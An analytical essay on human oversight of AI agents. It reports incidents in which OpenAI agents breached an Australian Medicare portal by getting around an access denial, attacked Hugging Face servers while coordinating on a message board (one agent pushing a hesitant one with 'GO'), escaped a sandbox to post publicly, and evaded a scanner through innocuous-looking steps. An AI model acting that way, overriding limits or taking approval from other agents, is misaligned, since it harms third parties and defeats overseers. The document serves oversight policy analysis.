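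Nobody noticed the breach when it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Almost 36 hours passed before the agency's staff saw the message. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. The prime minister's office learned of the breach four days later.

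OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have reported what it knew sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would look at why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

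On 10 November the Australian government published 18 recommendations from its review, including mandatory incident reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a website summary, reports that the government didn't release the findings, citing the *Guardian*.

Agreeing on the goal beforehand would hardly have helped, because looking up public spending figures is harmless. The agent went wrong when the portal denied it access to certain information and it found a way around the block. A person asked for approval at that moment would have had good reason to say no. An automated rule that stops any agent after a website denies it access would also have prevented the workaround. The harm was small mainly because the portal held nothing very sensitive.

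The case also shows how expensive after-the-fact review can be. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Few companies that use agents could afford such a search or would have kept the records it requires.

The Medicare incident is little evidence about agents in hospitals or clinics, because it involved a research agent and a statistics website, and no doctor was relying on the agent's work.

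### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack peaked between the 11th and 13th. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data.

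A single person couldn't have followed what the agents were doing during the attack on Hugging Face. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages on an improvised message board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

But people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. The table combines Axios and Forlini's reporting with OpenAI's account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

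| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The people who led the July response didn't grasp what this meant |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage that heavy agent activity had caused | Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing |
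| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, the day before, that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert about unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

People therefore had three chances to intervene before the attack, but did nothing that would have prevented it. More frequent checks of the same kind might not have helped, because each group saw only part of the problem. Knowing what the team in May had seen could have helped the staff who handled the outage. They also needed a clear rule for when to stop a test, such as whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission.

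The attack went undiscovered for a week, which gave the agents time to do more. From 13 to 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own systems, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster and, according to Axios, could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected.

OpenAI gives an example of how other agents can undermine one agent's caution. The agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board and set a six-minute deadline. Requiring an agent to wait for approval does little good if it accepts approval from another agent, so the software would have to check that the approval came from a person with the authority to give it.

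The task also pushed the agents towards risky behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they put in more effort. An unattended run needs an acceptable way to fail, such as a limit on time or effort after which the agent stops and reports that it couldn't finish. A person can then decide whether the task is worth another attempt.

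The test was unusual because it asked agents to find and exploit security weaknesses and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, though this is the company's own judgement in hindsight. If it is right, OpenAI had the monitoring but wasn't using it where its agents were most dangerous.

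### Monitoring the sequence of actions

On 20 July, the day it traced the attack to its agents, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about failures in a different setting. It describes an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after staff saw it do things that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

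In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a step at which earlier models had given up, and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but this couldn't undo the disclosure, because other contestants had already seen the results. Six later record-setting entries credited the post.

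In another case, an automated scanner blocked an action the agent attempted. The agent got around the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. It openly told the user what it was doing and said the same in its reasoning. Anyone who had read its comments could have stopped it, but a reviewer that judged each action separately might have allowed them all.

OpenAI concludes that a reviewer must consider what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed. It built a monitor that follows the whole run and checks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and decides whether the agent may continue. This is automated review with people handling the exceptions, but here the person judges a stretch of work instead of one command.

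Unlike an approval prompt, which comes before an action, the monitor can detect a pattern only after the agent has taken some of the steps. It can prevent the remaining steps but may be too late for the earlier ones. If the billing agent deletes the live invoices at step 40 and the pattern becomes clear at step 45, pausing the agent won't restore them. A company would still need a separate check before each irreversible action.

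To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't give the numbers, and it notes that the model may not repeat the same behaviour in a replay. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the agent had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so the low severity rating may partly reflect luck.

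OpenAI also found that its models recalled instructions less reliably as a run went on, and that training them to recall instructions kept them within those instructions for longer. This matters when users rely on agreeing on the goal at the start, because at step 4,000 the agent may still have to follow an instruction from step 1, such as keeping the old invoices. Repeating the limits at each checkpoint would be a simple precaution, and a permission rule that blocks deleting the invoices wouldn't depend on the agent's memory.

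A pause helps only if the person reviewing it makes a good decision, and in the experiment with 18 simulated actions, people with an automated reviewer still approved almost half of the overreach they saw. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often, which should make each alert more credible but could also cause the monitor to miss more. Where a mistake would be severe, the company could require someone other than the user to lift the pause. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to choose whether to stop the test, and they let it run. An automatic pause would have kept the agents stopped until somebody decided it was safe to continue.

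## What rules and governance proposals ask for

OpenAI decided for itself when its monitor would pause an agent and who could lift the pause. Laws and official guidance are beginning to specify some of these things for companies. These laws and guidance differ in what triggers a human review, whether the review comes before or after an action takes effect, who carries it out, and what a company would have to show a regulator.

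### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the official text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must design them so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to:

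- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a "halt in a safe state"

These abilities are required "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A more autonomous agent therefore needs stronger oversight, but the article does not specify whether that means more approvals, better monitoring or a faster way to stop the agent. The provider can build the oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the product.

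*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a 2026 paper that models penalties and human oversight, interprets Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. It also notes that Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act prescribes one specific check. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks can catch more false matches. If each person caught half of them and their mistakes were unrelated, a quarter would get through, compared with half if the second person just agreed with the first.

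Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, and Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 14 would apply to an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not to the billing agent, even if it had an administrator's password and could delete every invoice. Many coding and office agents would fall outside Article 14 for the same reason.

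The duties also don't apply yet. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for Annex I systems.

### Could an automated reviewer satisfy Article 14?

An automated reviewer can't be the overseer because it isn't a natural person, but it could be one of the measures that help people oversee an agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that oversight arranged in advance can meet the Article 14 standard. It supports this by matching features of a system's design, such as whether people can inspect it, to the abilities on the Act's list.

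Few people defend sending every action to a human reviewer. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), doing so "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that the required abilities suit agents at all, because those abilities presuppose a kind of control that is hard to establish in practice.

The value of human oversight depends largely on whether a person can still change the outcome. Suppose a recruitment agent sends rejection emails to 500 applicants, and an automated reviewer approves each one. After 200 emails, a recruiter notices that the agent has misread a foreign qualification. She can stop the remaining 300 emails but can't undo the 200 already sent. If the software held every rejection for a day before sending it, she could reverse all 500.

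So an automated reviewer could plausibly handle a high-risk agent's routine, reversible actions, as long as trained people monitor it and can step in. But it is hard to see how anyone could "override or reverse" an irreversible action they learn about only afterwards. A company might reply that these abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that being able to stop the agent is enough. That argument is weakest where a single action can seriously harm someone.

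Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk (open for consultation until 23 June 2026), adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in practice overturn its output.

Stopping an agent safely can also be difficult. If the billing agent has switched off the old invoicing program but not yet started the new one, stopping it leaves the company unable to bill anyone. A safe halt might mean finishing the switch or restoring the old program, and the developer has to build in that ability beforehand.

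### Showing that the oversight works

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to verify compliance. An assessor can confirm that a human operator can take control at any time, check that operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, and make sure the system records its actions. The first check is the easiest, but it can mislead because an operator who can press a working stop button when an assessor asks may still not notice a real problem.

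For recruitment systems, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for the company, such as who is responsible for oversight and whether they are trained to recognise the risks. A company could give good answers to all of these questions and still have overseers who approve nearly everything.

The duty on automation bias has the same weakness. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* calls over-reliance a failure the provision "anticipates and cannot prevent". Awareness alone seems to offer little protection, since the developers who knew of past incidents with agents reported more approvals without close review.

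More detailed requirements may come from standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, which is meant to put the Act's articles on logging, transparency and human oversight into practice. The paper warns that agents may evade oversight, and that any such standard has to address this. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, also offers a guide to Article 14.

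### Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus

Two documents from Singapore deal with agents more directly, but both are non-binding guidance. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Principle 10, on human oversight, combines approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

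Developers should build a way for an agent to pause and request human input, while deployers choose which forms of oversight to use. If an agent passes work to other agents, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep oversight consistent along the chain. Under this principle, the company running the billing agent couldn't avoid an approval by having a second agent delete the invoices.

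The mix fits the evidence better than any one form would, because each can catch mistakes that the others miss. But Principle 10 doesn't specify how reliable an agent has to be before people check it less. It also has developers use their agents' performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, so a company could be judging whether the agent it sells needs fewer approvals.

An agent's record may also go out of date. If the billing agent makes 1,000 correct deletions and the developer then replaces the underlying model, those deletions are weaker evidence of how the new version will behave. The same problem would arise if the agent were connected to another database. A workable rule for earned autonomy would therefore specify which changes bring back the original approval requirements.

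The report also cites researchers at Google DeepMind, who expect attackers to exploit human reviewers by wearing them down with requests or giving them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. An agent's record from honest use wouldn't show how well its approval process resists these attacks.

### Singapore's framework for companies

Singapore's government has its own framework for companies that use agents. It launched the first version in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. (IMDA is the government agency responsible for the framework.)

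The framework separates what an agent is able to do, given its tools and permissions, from how freely it decides what to do. It advises companies to limit the tools first, then choose points at which a person must approve an action. It suggests four triggers:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- Irreversible actions, such as making payments, deleting data permanently or sending messages.
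- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Limits set by the user, such as a maximum price for purchases.

The third trigger could catch behaviour that a list of dangerous actions would miss, such as the workaround in the Medicare case.

Taken literally, the second trigger would require a person to approve every customer message. But the framework presents the triggers as examples, so a company could approve a message template once and check only the messages that differ from it.

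IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, and that people be able to edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason for the decision. Reviewers need expertise in the subject, which people may lack if they use an agent to write code because they can't program. If nobody is available to answer a request, the software should refuse the action by default.

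To check whether oversight still works, companies should track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. IMDA says that reviewers who rarely reject or change actions may be approving them automatically, and that quick responses may indicate fatigue.

Refusal rates make poor targets, however. If a company told reviewers to refuse at least 5% of requests, a tired reviewer could meet the target by refusing 50 in every 1,000 at random, and would look more careful than a colleague who refused only the ten dangerous ones.

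### How one company applied it

The framework includes a case study of Dayos, a company that replaced its IT support system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers.

| Requests | Share | Who acts | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
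| Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | 60% | The agent, after the user confirms | Audits of a sample of actions |
| Faulty connections, changes to accounting categories | 30% | The agent, after an engineer approves | Before the fix |
| Live deployments, security changes | 10% | People only | The agent doesn't act |

Dayos gives its riskiest work to people instead of asking them to approve the agent's proposals. This avoids relying on someone to spot a bad command, though the people doing the work can make mistakes too. Dayos reserves approvals for the middle tier, where an engineer who knows the system reads a diagnosis along with the proposed fix.

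The lowest tier looks less safe than Dayos suggests. The company says mistakes there do no lasting damage because every action is reversible, but if the agent gives someone access to the wrong folder, that person can copy the files before anyone revokes the access. The audits are biweekly and cover only a sample, so the mistake may go unnoticed for some time. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the reviewer not be someone who benefits from approving, but here the user who confirms the action wants the access.

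In another case study, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets users permanently allow a type of command for a project. The software can still require a new approval if a later command of that type looks suspicious, for instance because it adds a step that writes an unexpected file.

### California's law on firing decisions

California has taken a narrower approach by requiring human review of decisions to discipline or fire someone, whatever technology an employer uses. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, from 1 July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to make either decision.

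If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision before the employer can use the output. That person can use the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't base the decision on it.

The law appears to let the reviewer either recheck the system's data or look for other evidence, and that choice could determine whether the review catches a mistake. Suppose a system recommends firing a warehouse worker for missing 12 shifts, but the badge reader at her entrance was broken. A reviewer who rechecks the attendance data will confirm the mistake, while one who asks her supervisor would learn that she was at work.

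Firing decisions are rarer than an agent's tool calls, so approval fatigue should be less of a problem. Disciplinary decisions may be more frequent than firings. A manager who had to review 60 flagged workers in an eight-hour day would have eight minutes for each, which is barely enough time to read a file and not enough to interview a witness.

The law also gives the affected worker a role in oversight. The employer must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. She can then ask for a description of the data the system used. Because she knows facts such as her own attendance, she may catch a mistake that the reviewer missed, although she receives the notice at the same time as the decision.

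If an employer is shown in a case to have used an automated system for such a decision, it has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives companies a reason to keep good records. But the law doesn't define "primarily", and the basic civil penalty is only $500 per violation. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which a large employer may fear more.

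Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* says the earlier version would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, and would usually have required notice before an employer used a system. California's law covers far fewer uses than the EU's Article 14, but it specifies what a person must do, which Article 14 mostly leaves to companies.

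### NIST's request and Anthropic's reply

*AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a request for information about the security of AI agents on 8 January 2026, with comments due by 9 March. One of its six priority areas was identity management, which covers how systems identify an agent and determine what it is allowed to do.

Identification is an older idea in agent governance. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI proposed practices for governing agentic systems. In 2024, Chan and colleagues assessed how agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs could make agents more visible, as Anthropic notes in its February study. Monitoring can reveal a problem, a log shows what happened, and an identifier shows whose agent did it. Singapore's framework now has counterparts to all three measures.

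In its reply to NIST's request, Anthropic (2026) pointed out a gap in NIST's existing guidance, which mostly assumes that harm comes from an attacker or from someone who deliberately misuses a system. An agent can also cause harm by misunderstanding a request, even when nobody has attacked it and it has permission to do what it does. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, and the agent might delete everything that fits either.

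What companies must report under an incident-reporting rule depends on how the rule defines an incident. According to Anthropic, NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on someone acting "without lawful authority". The lost emails might not count under that definition, and many of the mistakes that human oversight is supposed to catch would not.

### Anthropic's argument against mandated approvals

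Anthropic also argues that governments should not yet require particular forms of oversight, such as approval of every action. In its February study, the company writes that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene.

In its reply to NIST, Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action risks approval fatigue and removes much of the benefit of using an agent, since "the person might as well do the task directly". Agents also take many forms, so a rule written for today's coding tools could suit future products badly. Even plan review, which Anthropic favours, depends on plans being short enough to read.

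The evidence on approval fatigue supports this objection to having people approve every action. The objection is much weaker against having them approve a few clearly explained actions, which the studies of approval prompts didn't test. Anthropic itself would keep approval where it proves useful, and wants agents to flag irreversible actions. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the law should require a person to respond to those flags.

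Critics can also point out that an ability to intervene is hard to audit. Two hospitals might use the same agent to schedule operations, each with a trained employee, a dashboard and a working stop button. If the employee checks the dashboard every five minutes in one hospital and once a day in the other, the hospitals' documents could still be identical, and an inspector who visited for an afternoon might not see any difference. Even people who see a warning may not act on it, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

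Anthropic also benefits from flexible rules because it sells agents, and it says that realising their full value requires "granting them meaningful independence". Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that less human oversight leaves more room for agents to misread what users want.

Anthropic told NIST that market incentives broadly favour security, because large companies and regulated industries want guarantees before they trust agents with sensitive work. Those customers will demand protection for themselves, but they have less reason to pay for protecting outsiders, such as someone who receives a wrong bill.

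Anthropic's argument may be right despite its commercial interest, and researchers outside the company have also found that people approve requests without reading them. But that interest is a good reason not to let companies define "able to intervene" for themselves. If regulators accept Anthropic's standard, they need a way to test it.

### Four ways to regulate oversight

These proposals draw on four basic designs. A law could combine them, but each would make a company produce different evidence.

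| Design | What triggers human review | When | Who reviews | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of named actions | An action on a fixed list | Before it takes effect | Someone with authority to refuse | Approval records, and software that blocks the action without one |
| Tested ability to intervene | An alert, or a problem someone notices | During the run | A trained overseer | Results of unannounced drills |
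| Logging with incident reporting | Harm, or a near miss | Afterwards | The company, then a regulator | Complete logs and prompt reports |
| Measured reviewer performance | Any action sent for review | Usually before it takes effect | A person, an automated reviewer or both | Share of planted dangerous actions caught |

Requiring approval for named actions is the only one of the four designs that guarantees a human decision before an irreversible action. It is also easy to enforce, because software can block deletion of the invoices until someone with the right role approves it. But an approval record can't show whether that person understood the request. The list of named actions also needs updating as agents get new tools. If it includes "delete" but not "archive for 24 hours, then erase", an agent could do the same damage without triggering a review.

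A company can test whether an overseer is able to intervene by staging a harmless fault without warning and measuring how long the overseer takes to notice it and stop the agent. If the agent takes ten actions a minute, and the overseer needs six minutes to notice the fault and one to stop the agent, the agent completes 70 actions in that time. This might be acceptable for edits to a test copy, but not for payments. A regulator could limit the possible loss and let the company meet the limit with a slower agent, a better alarm or smaller payments. But if a single action can exceed the limit, no overseer can react fast enough, so the action needs approval beforehand.

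Logging and incident reporting put the least burden on people while an agent works. The AI Act already requires logging for high-risk systems, and Australia's review after the Medicare breach recommended mandatory incident reporting. Reports from many companies would also give regulators the evidence they now lack about which unreviewed actions cause harm.

A log doesn't help until somebody looks at it, which took OpenAI 54 days in the Medicare case. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident wouldn't shorten that delay, and might even discourage companies from looking. Regulators could instead require a search of the logs at fixed intervals, covering a sample of routine actions and every irreversible one.

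Testing reviewers directly would address the main problem with approvals. A company would mix fake requests, which do nothing if approved, in with the real ones. Some would look dangerous and others acceptable, and the company would count how many of each its reviewers refused. If it counted only the dangerous ones, a reviewer could pass by refusing everything.

To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 90% of dangerous actions, a company needs to see that reviewer catch 29 planted cases in a row. Someone who sees three requests a day, one in 20 of them planted, would need 193 working days, or about nine months, to see that many, while an automated reviewer could finish the test in minutes. Ten such people could reach 29 cases together in about a month, but the company could then miss that one of them approves everything.

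Few reviewers would currently pass. Someone who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, would almost certainly fail within the first three cases. Auto mode's reviewer, at 89%, falls just short of the 90% standard. The threshold should therefore depend on how much damage a missed action could do. An outside body would have to choose the planted cases, because a company could pass easily by planting obvious ones.

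For the few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting invoices, the most convincing rule would require a company to get a person's approval first and to show with measurements that its reviewers catch bad requests. If they don't, the company would have to redesign the requests, choose other reviewers or take the deletion tool away from the agent.
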